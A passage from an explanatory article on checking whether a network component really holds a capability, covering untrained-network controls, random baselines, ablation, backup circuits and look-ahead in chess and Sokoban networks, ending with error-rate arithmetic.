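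Béna and Goodman (2021) used this control in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, when testing whether the two halves of a network perform different functions if few connections join them. Each half had 100 neurons and received its own handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the two digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. Each half could therefore specialise in its own digit and send the other half only whether that digit was odd or even.

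To measure specialisation, Béna and Goodman trained a mask to name one of the digits using 5 per cent of the network's weights, then counted how many of those weights lay in each half. If all of them lay in the half that saw the digit, that half was fully specialised. They also trained masks on untrained networks, and these did substantially worse than the masks on trained ones. They give no scores, so the size of the gap is unknown.

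This control supports the claim that the masks found something training had produced. It is less useful for the measure of specialisation, which depends on where the selected weights are, not how well they perform. In an untrained network with few connections between its halves, most of the information about a digit is in the half that sees it, so a mask would probably select weights there too. Comparing the locations of the selected weights in trained and untrained networks would have tested this.

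Untrained networks also led Béna and Goodman to change another of their tests. They had planned to retrain only the final layer of each half to name a digit, but this worked extremely well even when the other weights were random. The activations of 100 neurons contain so much information about the image that a retrained final layer can recognise the digit by itself. They therefore added a bottleneck of five neurons before the final layer, enough to indicate which digit it was but too few to pass on much of the image.

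With the bottleneck in place, the halves specialised only when fewer than about 1 per cent of the possible connections joined them. A third measure, based on correlations between activations, gave the same threshold. The mask measure rose more gradually, increasing substantially below about 11 per cent. Two halves could therefore look almost separate in a wiring diagram with little specialisation, so a researcher cannot infer a component's function from its boundaries.

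### Isolating and removing the same component

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, combined isolation, removal and an untrained control in one study. They asked whether a network that learns a rule with two parts handles the parts separately. In one task, the network received four images, each containing two shapes. In three images, one shape was inside the other and touching it, and the network had to pick out the fourth, which broke this rule. It could check "inside" and "touching" separately, or compare each image with a stored template of the whole rule.

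After training the networks, they trained a mask to check only "inside", using examples in which it did not matter whether the shapes touched. They then tested the mask on two new sets of examples. In one set, the odd image broke only the "inside" part of the rule, and in the other it broke only the "touching" part. If the network handles the two parts separately, the results should look like this:

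| What the researcher keeps | Odd image breaks "inside" | Odd image breaks "touching" |
|---|---|---|
| "Inside" mask only | High accuracy | Low accuracy |
| Everything except the "inside" mask | Low accuracy | High accuracy |

If the network uses a template, the two columns should be about the same in both rows.

Lepori and colleagues ran this test on two designs of image network, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, using rules that each combined two of three properties: "inside", "touching" and the number of shapes. They also tested a small language model, BERT-Small, which had to find the ungrammatical sentence among four. The two parts of that rule were whether the subject was singular or plural and whether the verb was singular or plural. A similar task used pronouns such as "himself" and "themselves".

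This gave 16 combinations of network design, task and part of the rule. In all 16, the isolated mask did significantly better on its own part than on the other part. But deleting the mask affected the two parts significantly differently in only 8 of the 16. For example, in ResNet50 networks that had learned the rule about number and touching, deleting the mask for touching mainly damaged touching, but deleting the mask for number did not affect the two parts significantly differently. The researchers suggest that these networks handle touching in one set of weights and spread the handling of number more widely.

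#### What the untrained networks could do

The same searches on untrained networks also produced masks that could do one part of a rule but not the other. Someone relying on an isolation test alone would therefore have concluded that a network with random weights had a separate component for checking "inside".

The removal test gave different results. In untrained ResNet50 networks, accuracy on both parts of the task was at chance after the subnetwork selected by the mask was removed, as expected, because these networks could not do the task before removal either. Untrained BERT-Small networks often did well on the part of the task that the mask had been trained for and badly on the other, the opposite of what we would expect from separate components. A mask search can build a capability that passes an isolation test, but producing the right pattern of damage as well is much harder, because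 the search is trained only to make the isolated subnetwork work.

Comparing trained and untrained networks also weakened some of the main results. Three of the six ResNet50 results did not differ significantly from those of untrained networks: both parts of the inside-and-touching rule, and number in the number-and-touching rule. One of the three networks trained on the inside-and-touching rule had also reached only 76 per cent accuracy on it, so the evidence there was already weak. The other ResNet50 results and all the BERT-Small results did differ from those of untrained networks.

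The comparison was also somewhat biased towards the trained networks. For each mask, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the layer at which masking began. Among the masks that reached 90 per cent accuracy on their own part, they chose the settings for which removal best separated the two parts. They then used the same settings on the untrained networks. They measured the final results on separate examples, so the results didn't depend on the examples used to choose the settings, but the settings could still suit trained networks better. It would have been stricter to choose the best of the 24 combinations for the untrained networks too.

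#### When the label claims too much

Even a component that passes both tests may do something simpler than its label suggests. In the sentences for BERT-Small, the subject was always the second word, as in "the farmer near the parent is old", so a component that seemed to detect whether the subject was singular might only have been detecting whether the second word was singular.

Lepori and colleagues point this out. It does not affect their conclusion, because they asked only whether the network keeps two functions apart, not how it performs either. But anyone looking for a component that identifies subjects would get a false positive. An untrained control would not reveal the error, since the network may have learned to check the second word. Testing sentences that put the subject elsewhere, such as "near the parents the farmer sleeps", would reveal it.

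### Beating random subgraphs

An isolated component might also pass because almost any part of the network of that size would. To rule this out, researchers compare the component with randomly chosen parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale with five Pythia language models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

Their main task was copying. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. To find a circuit, they started with all the connections between attention heads and MLP layers, and removed those that barely affected the model's output. They did this with words from each of four frequency bands and with a mixture of all four. Three searches for each of these five conditions in each of the five models gave 75 circuits.

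The researchers compared each circuit with 100 random sets with the same number of connections. All 75 circuits outperformed all 100 of their random sets. When they removed a circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to 0 per cent in 69 cases. In the other six, the model got one example right out of 225.

#### How demanding the comparison is

Randomly chosen connections are a weak baseline. The largest model has 80,581 connections, and its circuits contained about 3 per cent of them. A random 3 per cent will seldom form a continuous path from the input to the output, and Bayat Makou and colleagues did not require their random sets to do so.

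Another of their experiments shows how much this can matter. A faster method scores each connection separately and keeps the highest-scoring ones, without checking that they join up. At the same circuit size, it recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the accuracy of the four larger models, compared with 79 to 99 per cent for the original method. If connections chosen by score can do this badly, beating random ones is an easy test to pass. Random sets that form complete paths would be a better comparison.

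Comparing a circuit with random sets also can't show whether the search created the capability. In the four-neuron example, neurons 1, 2 and 4 are the only set of three that produces the right sum, yet the network never learned to add. The removal results are stronger evidence, because the four larger models could do the copying task almost perfectly beforehand and lost the ability without the circuit. Removing random sets of the same size would still be a useful check, since any damage on that scale might have had the same effect.

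#### Keeping more than the component

A test can also be too lenient if it leaves parts outside the component switched on. For example, if a circuit includes one connection from an attention head to a later layer, a strict test keeps only that connection, but a common alternative keeps all of the head's outgoing connections, including those the search rejected.

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the difference on the connections shared by all five conditions. Accuracy was higher under the lenient test, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. In the largest model, therefore, nearly all the apparent success came from connections outside the component. A researcher who reports a circuit as a list of connections needs to test exactly that list.

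### Different circuits that do the same job

The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, which might suggest that the models copy the two kinds of word in different ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this and found no reliable evidence for it.

Overlap here is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either, the same measure Csordás and colleagues used. In the largest model, circuits for different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37. Two searches on the same band, using different words, produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.39, so most of the variation came from the search itself.

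They then asked whether the connections that appeared in only one condition were useful only there. They started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those found only with, say, rare words, and measured how much accuracy rose on rare words and on everything else. From this they calculated

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the original condition.

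A transfer efficiency near 0 per cent would mean that the connections are specialised, and 100 per cent would mean that they help equally in all conditions. In the largest model, the extra connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by 73.3 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97 per cent. The lowest was 81 per cent, in the smallest model, which was poor at the task. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

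The circuits probably differ because the models have interchangeable connections and the search removes them one at a time. Suppose either of two connections can carry a signal. The search removes whichever one it tests first, because the other still works. The second is now essential and stays in the circuit. Small differences between inputs can determine which one remains, so the resulting circuits look different but do the same job.

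#### Whether the method could have found a difference

Like Csordás and colleagues, Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their method could have given the opposite result. They trained small transformers on a task where the first word of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLP layers.

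The researchers then applied the same method to these six models. This time, transfer efficiency between the two rules was about −6 per cent, so connections specific to one rule slightly hurt performance on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

#### What one circuit can establish

A circuit that passes all these tests can do the task, but other sets of connections might do it equally well. Only 1 per cent of the connections specific to one condition appeared in all three searches, compared with 57 to 82 per cent of those common to every condition. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve almost all of the full circuits' accuracy. Repeating the search and keeping the connections that recur is therefore a practical way to separate the stable part of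 a circuit from connections found by chance.

The circuits in each model seem to be variations on one copying mechanism with some interchangeable parts. If they were independent mechanisms, removing one circuit should have left another able to do the task, but accuracy fell to almost nothing. Bayat Makou and colleagues say the models might also have separate routes for the same computation, but that their evidence does not settle the question.

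They found a similar pattern in a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, where transfer efficiency was 94 to 99 per cent. Both experiments used a single family of models. Neither checked whether circuits used the same connection at different positions in the text, so differences of that kind could have gone unnoticed.

### Trying a component on other tasks

If circuits with different parts can do the same job, comparing parts is a poor way to tell whether two capabilities share a mechanism. Researchers can instead run the circuit for one task on the other task. Hanna and colleagues compared the two approaches in five language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

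They studied ten tasks. Five concerned the form of language, mostly grammar, such as making a verb agree with its subject or giving the plural of an invented word like "trult". The other five needed reasoning or knowledge, such as keeping track of which box holds an apple or naming a country's capital. For each task, they took the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85 per cent of the model's performance. The average circuit contained 0.7 to 3 per cent of the model's connections, depending on the task.

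#### Comparing parts and comparing performance

The circuits for different grammar tasks had few connections in common, although they should have had many if a model had a single region for grammar. The median overlap between two of these circuits was 0.15, compared with 0.11 between a grammar circuit and a reasoning or knowledge circuit. Both are well above chance, since random circuits containing 1 and 3 per cent of a model's connections would overlap by less than 0.01. But much of the overlap came from MLP-to-MLP connections that every task used.

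Hanna and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured its faithfulness there. If m is the full model's score on a task, m_C is the circuit's score, and m₀ is the model's score when it runs entirely on an altered input that calls for a different answer, then

F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀).

F is 1 for a circuit that matches the full model and 0 for one that contributes nothing. The table gives the median F for each kind of pair.

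| Pair of tasks | Overlap in connections | Faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Two grammar tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two reasoning or knowledge tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

Although circuit overlap barely distinguishes the groups, sorting tasks by which circuits could perform them put all five grammar tasks in one cluster, apart from the reasoning and knowledge tasks. The separation was even clearer when the researchers built circuits from whole attention heads and MLP layers, or from individual neurons, instead of connections.

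#### How much the circuits could do

The scores are low in absolute terms. Suppose we score subject-verb agreement as the probability of correct verbs minus the probability of incorrect ones, and the full model scores 0.9. With the altered input, which swaps a singular subject for a plural one or the reverse, it scores −0.9. A circuit from another grammar task with a faithfulness of 0.11 would score about −0.7. That is slightly better than −0.9, but the model would still give incorrect verbs a much higher probability than correct ones.

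None of these circuits would therefore pass as a general grammar component at any reasonable pass mark, although the results suggest that grammar tasks share some mechanisms that a comparison of parts would miss. By contrast, the frequency experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only the words. In the four larger models, circuits kept 93 to 99 per cent of their accuracy on the other conditions.

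Two circuits can also share many parts and still lack what the other's task needs. Three of the reasoning tasks, which involve keeping track of people or objects, had circuits with an average overlap of 0.27, among the highest in the study. But these tasks stood out much less as a group when the researchers ran their circuits on one another's tasks.

Hanna and colleagues consider performance an important measure because overlap counts every connection equally, whereas a circuit does well on a new task only if it contains the connections that matter most for that task. But large circuits tend to do better on other tasks because they contain more of the model, although the large circuit for tracking objects in boxes did not. A circuit can also score well without capturing the mechanism, because it leaves out connections that work against the right answer.

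#### Choosing the other tasks

The right extra tasks depend on what the researcher wants to call the component. For a suspected adder, useful ones include subtracting, comparing two numbers and copying a number. If the component passes all of them, it may be a large, general part of the network, and "adder" is too narrow a name. If it adds numbers but can't copy one or compare two, the name fits better.

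A component for a broader capability, such as grammar, should also pass on related tasks that the search did not use. If it passes only on agreement, it can be called a component for agreement. In both cases the researcher identifies the component by what it can do, and the list of weights or connections is only one way to specify it.

### The checks in order

The first two checks are cheap, and the later ones need new searches or new tasks.

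1. **Test only the selected parts.** Disable every weight or connection outside the component. This catches a pass that depends on parts the search did not select.
2. **Compare with random parts of the same size.** Where possible, use random sets that form complete paths from input to output. This catches a task so easy that almost any part of the network would pass.
3. **Remove the component from the full network.** Check that the capability suffers more than other abilities do, and more than it does when random parts of the same size are missing. This catches a component that can do the task but that the network does not rely on.
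4. **Run the same search on an untrained network.** Allow it as many attempts at choosing settings as the trained network had. This catches a capability that the search built.
5. **Repeat the search with different examples.** Compare what the resulting components can do as well as which parts they contain. This catches the mistake of treating one of several interchangeable circuits as the only one.
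6. **Try the component on tasks the search did not use.** Include closely related tasks, unrelated ones, and versions that rule out shortcuts such as checking the second word. This catches a label that is too broad, too narrow or simply wrong.

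## Why a component can fail and still have the capability

The checks in the previous section catch components that researchers wrongly credited with a capability. A test can also reject a component that has the capability. This error is harder to notice because researchers have little reason to re-examine a component that failed. It has at least six causes, and each leaves different signs.

### Missing inputs

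A component can fail in isolation because it relies on earlier parts of the network, as induction heads do.

The chess program Leela Chess Zero uses a transformer with one token for each of the 64 squares. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found an attention head that helps the network use its follow-up move, the one it will make after the opponent replies. The head carries information from the square where the follow-up move will land to the square where the immediate move will land. Earlier layers have to represent the follow-up move first, so if a researcher ran the head by itself on a chess position, it would have nothing to carry and would fail a test of looking ahead.

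If a component produces nonsense by itself but removing it ruins the full network's performance, it is probably missing inputs it needs. The researcher can record the activations that the component receives in the full network and feed it those. But earlier parts of the network may have already done the task. In an addition test, for example, a component that merely copies its input will pass if the earlier parts have already added the numbers. So the researcher should also check whether a simple probe can read the answer from the recorded inputs. The researcher could instead expand the component to include the parts that supply its inputs, but a pass would then show only that the larger group has the capability.

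### Unfamiliar values

A working component can also fail because disabling the rest of the network gives it inputs that did not occur in training. The warning sign is that the result changes with the method used to replace the disabled values, or that random changes of the same size reduce performance as much.

Jenner told Filan, in the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that subtracting a probe's direction for the follow-up move from the activations of the chess network Leela often ruined its play, but so did other changes to the activations. The damage was therefore weak evidence about whether the direction represented the move.

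A better ablation keeps values close to normal. The Sokoban network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* stores information between moves in 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that lines up with the board. The researchers erased a channel's stored value and let the network recompute it from the current board, so the channel lost only what it had carried over from earlier. Doing this to the 59 channels they had identified as holding the plan reduced the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6 per cent. Doing it to the other 37 reduced the rate by 10.5 per cent, so the procedure itself did limited damage.

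A gentle ablation removes less, so in an isolation test, a part that the researcher thinks is disabled might still be helping. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess model that reasons in hidden activations instead of written text, addresses this by applying six interventions of increasing severity to the same activations. This takes more computing time, but the study uses several interventions because an effect that appears under only one may be a side effect of that intervention.

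### Backup components

Some components do little until a researcher disables another component, then take over its work. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair, or the hydra effect. As with the toy network's second adder, removing the main component then changes little, so a researcher who relies on a removal test may reject that component. A component can also fail when tested alone because it shares the work with others. If three heads each add a third of the evidence for the right answer, each may fall short of the pass mark on its own.

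Redundancy is likely when a component passes a test in isolation but removing it does no harm, or when removing two components does much more damage than their separate effects combined. Jenner told Filan about a similar pattern in the chess network Leela, in positions where either of two moves would start a checkmate. Interfering with one move left Leela's estimate of its chances high, while interfering with both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined. The redundancy in this case was in the chess position. Jenner's team tried only a few puzzles and did not publish the results.

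The number of combinations to test grows quickly with their size. Leela has 360 attention heads, which make 64,620 pairs and about 7.7 million groups of three. It takes less computation to remove the component and run the original search again on what remains.

#### Searching again after removal

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* used this method on four models. The models had to continue sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for an inanimate cause. For each model, the researchers found the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, deleted it and repeated the search.

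The best replacement circuit they found had a faithfulness of only 0.0004 in GPT-2 and less in the other three models. Even when they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked connections, no replacement had a faithfulness above 0.06. Deleting other groups of 20 connections did much less damage, and the most damaging group they tried still left faithfulness at 0.58.

This is good evidence against a second compact circuit of the kind the search can find. But the search could miss redundancy spread thinly over the network, and the study notes that a backup might need a different objective, different data or a much larger set of connections.

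The search ranks each connection by the estimated effect of changing it. If a hundred connections can substitute for one another, changing any one of them makes little difference, so they may all rank low and a circuit of limited size will leave most of them out.

A backup might also rely on the same early connections as the main circuit. One of the most important connections runs from the input to the first MLP layer. Cutting it could keep information about the verb from reaching the backup, no matter how many copies of the later computation the model contains.

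Finally, the deleted connections still carry a signal. To measure faithfulness, the researchers run the model on the inanimate sentence and restore the chosen connections to their values from the animate one. All the other connections continue to push the output towards an inanimate noun. A backup that activates only when the main circuit is inactive might never activate, and the opposing signal might outweigh a weak backup.

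#### Small circuits that the model can do without

In another study, *Sparse Transformer*, removal often left more of the behaviour intact. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active can contribute at any token. They looked for small groups of neurons that reproduce a single prediction, such as "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the".

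They then measured what fraction of the model's original probability for the word remained when they set every neuron outside the group to zero, and what fraction remained when they set only the group to zero. For a group that is both sufficient and necessary, the first fraction would be close to 1 and the second close to 0.

| Predicted word | Neurons in the group | Probability kept by the group alone | Probability left without the group |
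|---|---|---|---|
| mirror | 3 | 0.961 | 0.905 |
| read | 10 | 0.961 | 0.596 |
| eat | 11 | 0.956 | 0.198 |
| cry | 15 | 0.989 | 0.009 |

Three neurons were enough to produce the prediction "mirror", but removing them had little effect on it. Expanding the group to 20 neurons and removing them all still left 0.625 of the probability. "Mirror" and "read" were the only 2 of the 16 predictions for which removing a group of up to 50 neurons did not lower this figure to 0.2.

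Korznikov and colleagues take these cases as signs of redundant pathways. Unfamiliar values are a less likely explanation than usual, since almost every neuron in this model is at zero most of the time. But the groups contain only MLP neurons, so the attention layers kept running in both tests and may hold some of the spare capacity. Either way, a researcher who ran only a removal test would have dismissed the three "mirror" neurons, even though they can support the prediction when every other neuron is off.

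### No separable part

When a network is redundant, several parts can each perform the task. A capability can also depend on small contributions from so much of the network that no modestly sized part can perform the task alone.

Leela's playing strength builds up across its layers. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) disabled every layer after a chosen point and let the remaining layers pick moves. They had the resulting players play one another and rated them on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength. The first 6 layers scored 993, the first 11 scored 1,082, the first 14 scored 1,670 and all 15 scored 2,268. If the pass mark were 2,000, only the whole network would count as a chess player. However, the early scores may be too low, because early layers might represent good moves in a form that the output stage cannot use.

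A capability is probably spread out if the score rises gradually with the size of the component and no small component stands out. In the Sokoban network, erasing a random 37 of the 59 plan channels lowered the solve rate by 41.3 per cent, compared with 57.6 per cent for erasing all 59. About 63 per cent of the channels therefore accounted for about 72 per cent of the loss, which suggests that the plan is not confined to a few channels.

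The animacy circuits are another example of components that have a capability but fail some tests of it. They contained 1.74 per cent of the connections in Qwen 3 and 7 to 13 per cent in the other models. When the researchers changed both the sentences and the candidate words, the full models still chose correctly 84 to 94 per cent of the time, but the circuits did so only 5 to 52 per cent of the time. Other parts of the models must help with animacy in these new cases. A researcher who tested the circuits only on the new sentences would have rejected them, although they handle animacy in the original ones.

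When a component fails a test, one solution is to keep enlarging it until it passes. But a component containing most of the network passes almost any test the network passes, so it no longer helps to locate the capability. The other solution is to test for something narrower, such as choosing between people and inanimate causes after a passive verb. That may give a component of manageable size, but it would cover only part of the original capability.

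### Cutting in the wrong places

A capability may have a separable part that does not match the units the researcher is testing. Korznikov and colleagues produced an example by compressing one layer of their sparse model. They trained a layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the original layer of 8,192, then compared which neurons were active together.

When a neuron in the original layer was active, about 20 neurons in the compressed layer accounted for 80 per cent of the matching activity. It took about 150 original neurons to account for the same share of the activity matching one compressed neuron. One compressed neuron had four unrelated functions, including predicting parts of the body after "own" and expressions of time after "upon".

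If a researcher tests the compressed neurons one at a time for the body-part job, each may fail because it contains only a fraction of that job. Keeping all 20 neurons would preserve most of the job but also include many other jobs. The choice of units may be the problem when each unit responds to unrelated things, or when a component fails in one set of units but passes in another.

The layer at which researchers intervene also matters. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied a language model that chooses moves in a board game. The researchers took 100 pairs of boards with different best moves, ran the model on one board, and replaced the activations at the answer position with those from the other. At layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 when they replaced nothing and 12 when they used an unrelated board. The same replacement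 at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect, possibly because information about the board had not yet reached the answer position. Someone who had tried only those three layers might have concluded that the model did not use the board to choose its move.

Testing every layer is simple but slow. Learning new units is more involved, and the new units can also be wrong. Korznikov and colleagues could measure this error because they knew the real units in their sparse model. They trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct a layer's output, and a transcoder, a similar network that predicts the layer's output from its input. Both had the correct number of units and the correct number active at once.

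The researchers then measured how closely each real neuron's contribution matched the nearest learned one, where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.465 for the autoencoder and 0.709 for the transcoder. The transcoder's units were better, but neither method fully recovered the units the network was using, even under these favourable conditions.

### Looking for the wrong form

Finally, a component can fail because the test is designed for one way of representing the answer and the network uses another. The best-studied example is planning in game-playing networks, where a plan could be represented as future boards, future moves or something more abstract.

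#### Decoding whole boards

In 2024, researchers tried to detect planning by decoding the states a network was considering. They assumed that a network would represent future states in the same format as the current one. If so, a decoder trained to reconstruct the current state from early activations should also be able to reconstruct the states under consideration from later activations.

They first tried this on the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead and simple rules determine the next grid. They trained a recurrent network to predict how many cells would be alive after two to four steps, which probably requires working out the grids in between. They then trained a decoder to reconstruct the starting grid, with an extra penalty for output that did not look like a real grid, and applied the decoder to later activations.

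Nobody had trained the decoder to reproduce the later grids, but its output correlated with them at an average of 0.73 to 0.93 in seven versions of the experiment. The network had no choices to make, so the experiment tested decoding, not planning. The set-up favoured the method, because the network was trained to count the cells in the starting grid as well, which made it more likely to use the same format at the beginning and the end.

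The next experiment used a pretrained AlphaZero chess model with its weights unchanged. The decoder learned to produce the current board from the first layer, and the board after the chosen move from the last layer before the outputs. Applied to the layers in between, it often produced the current board with pieces added or missing, apparently at random. It sometimes produced boards that a legal queen move could reach, but not consistently.

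They found no evidence of planning and concluded that the model might not be searching or the technique might have failed. They thought that networks probably plan in more abstract terms than the position of every piece, and that a decoder trained on whole boards could not detect such plans.

#### Tracing future moves in Leela

Jenner and colleagues looked for future moves instead of future boards. They guessed that Leela would store information about a move on the squares the move involves, because its output stage scores each move using only those squares. Their main experiment had four steps.

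1. Start with 900,000 chess puzzles and keep the roughly 22,500 that Leela solves and a weaker version of it does not.
2. For each puzzle, make a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, that greatly affects Leela's choice of move but hardly affects the weaker network's.
3. Run Leela on the original board, but replace the activations on one square in one layer with those from the changed board.
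4. Measure how much the log odds of the correct move fall.

In layer 10, replacing the activations on the square where the follow-up move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The average effect was 0.55 for the most influential other square in each puzzle, leaving out the changed square and the one where the immediate move lands.

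They then tested the attention head that carries information between the two landing squares. One of the head's 4,096 attention values controls how much the immediate move's square attends to the follow-up move's square. Setting this value to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads link squares that are one move apart for a particular piece, such as a knight. The researchers took the heads for the piece making the follow-up move and blocked information leaving the square where that piece would land. They meant this to hide the move's consequences while leaving the move itself visible. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles used for this experiment.

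A probe that compares pairs of squares predicted with 92 per cent accuracy where the follow-up move would land. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on an untrained copy of Leela. The interventions make it unlikely that the probe was picking up information Leela never uses, which the probe's accuracy alone could not rule out.

These results do not show a full search. Jenner told Filan that the team would have liked to find a clear search tree but settled for the broader claim that the network represents specific future moves and uses them to choose the current one. Some puzzles showed no effect. A follow-up study, *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025), found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves, but that this varies greatly with the position.

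Together, the chess studies suggest that the whole-board decoder missed something, but they do not prove it, because they used different networks and positions. The AlphaZero model begins with a convolutional layer, which combines neighbouring squares, while Leela is a transformer. Jenner and colleagues also chose positions that were especially likely to need look-ahead. Applying the whole-board decoder to Leela on the same puzzles would be a direct test. If it detected nothing there, it would have missed look-ahead that other methods can detect.

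#### When later layers override the answer

A test that checks only a network's final output can miss a correct move favoured by an earlier layer. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which some intermediate layer of Leela favoured the correct move but the full network chose another.

The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these positions. Probes read the follow-up move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that Leela solved. Setting the same single attention value to zero also lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of cases. But 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice, and Leela's late layers increasingly favour safe play.

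Sandmann and colleagues tested whether this preference was responsible by changing the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let Leela solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before, so it probably does more than let the network output answers it had already found.

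A researcher who scored only the final move would record a failure of look-ahead whenever the network found the right move in an earlier layer but output a wrong one. Testing the output of earlier layers as well can catch these cases, but their activations must first be translated into moves, and that translation can also fail.

#### Reading the plan in the network's own form

The Sokoban studies are a closer comparison than the chess ones, because they used the same kind of network throughout. In Sokoban, what happens on a square depends on the squares next to it, so Bush and colleagues expected the network to plan square by square and did not look for whole boards. For each square, one of their probes predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it, if any did. The probe did almost as well when given only that square's activations as when also given those of the surrounding squares,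 which supported their expectation.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* then traced the plan without probes. In the channels that hold plans for boxes, a high value at a square means that a box there will move in the channel's direction. Other channels do the same for the player. The researchers could therefore edit a plan by changing these values, and they measured how often this made the network take a different action that they had chosen.

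| Part of the plan | Success when editing with probes | Success when editing the channels |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of boxes | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Movement of the player | 20.7% | 53.2% |

For boxes, either method would have shown that the network uses its plan. For the player's own movement, the probe's result was so weak that a researcher with a pass mark of 50 per cent would have missed that the network uses its plan there too. Even the higher figure is probably too low, because these channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box, and the researchers did not exclude the cases where it was.

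The channels also contained information that the original question did not cover. Sometimes two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network holds the later push in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term one after the first box has passed. A probe that tests only for the next push cannot detect the later one.

Knowing the form of the plan also explained why the whole network failed on larger boards. It had trained on 10-by-10 boards and struggled to maintain long paths on larger ones. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level. Its earlier failure at that size did not mean it lacked a planning mechanism. The researchers used this kind of tracing to find similar plan-building weights in four more networks, but they had to inspect every channel by hand, which would be much harder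 in a large language model.

### Telling a miss from an absence

When a component fails, the capability may be missing from that component or from the whole network, so the researcher should test the full network first. If it can do the task, the capability exists somewhere in it. Otherwise, its intermediate layers are still worth checking, as the forgotten puzzles show.

The next test is to remove the component from the full network. If performance falls much further on the task than on other tasks, the component probably contributes, and the researcher can retest it with recorded inputs or together with the parts it works with. If performance doesn't change, either the component lacks the capability or another part of the network is compensating for its removal. To tell which, the researcher can also disable any parts whose effect on the output grew after the removal. A sudden loss of performance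 would suggest that those parts were acting as a backup.

A positive control, which applies the test to something known to have the capability, helps show whether the test can detect it. The Game of Life experiment was the positive control for the whole-board decoder, but its network was very different from the chess model. A closer control would be a chess network of the same design, trained to predict a position several moves ahead. That network would have to represent something about future positions, in whatever format. If the decoder found nothing there either, its failure on the original model would be poor evidence that the model lacks the capability.

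Researchers can also test what would follow if a capability were absent. If a chess network judges positions only by how they look now, the square of a future move should matter no more than other squares of similar importance on the current board. The network should also do much worse on puzzles where the obvious move loses. Meeting both predictions would be stronger evidence that the network can't look ahead than failing a probe alone. Researchers would still have to show that the same tests give the opposite result in a network like Leela.

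Every retest gives a component without the capability another chance to pass, so the researcher should repeat the untrained-network control and use new examples before concluding that the earlier test missed the capability.

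## How many misses to accept

Retesting reduces misses but increases false positives, a trade-off described by the test's sensitivity and false-positive rate. Sensitivity is the share of components with the capability that pass, so the miss rate is one minus the sensitivity. The false-positive rate is the share of components without the capability that pass.

### What a pass and a failure are worth

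In an invented example, a researcher tests 1,000 candidate components, of which 100 have the capability. The test passes 40 of those 100 (40 per cent) and 18 of the other 900 (2 per cent). A pass therefore raises the probability that a component has the capability from 10 to 69 per cent (40 of 58), while a failure lowers it only to 6.4 per cent (60 of 942).

The same calculation is quicker with odds:

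odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

The odds before the test are 1 to 9. For a pass, the likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, 0.40 / 0.02 = 20, which gives odds of 20 to 9. For a failure, the ratio is the miss rate divided by the share of the other components that fail, 0.60 / 0.98 = 0.61, which changes the odds much less. Halving the false-positive rate would double the ratio for a pass but leave the ratio for a failure almost the same. To make failures more informative, the researcher has to raise the sensitivity.

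The probability that a candidate which passes has the capability also depends on how common the capability is among the candidates. If only 1 candidate in 1,000 had it, a pass on the same test would raise the probability to 2 per cent. A researcher who tests parts at random therefore needs a much lower false-positive rate than one who tests a few parts that other evidence already points to.

Suppose the researcher adds a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests err independently. Accepting a pass on either test raises the sensitivity to 1 − 0.6² = 64 per cent and the false-positive rate to 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4 per cent. Requiring a pass on both tests lowers both rates.

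| What counts as a pass | Passes among the 100 with the capability | Passes among the 900 without it | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
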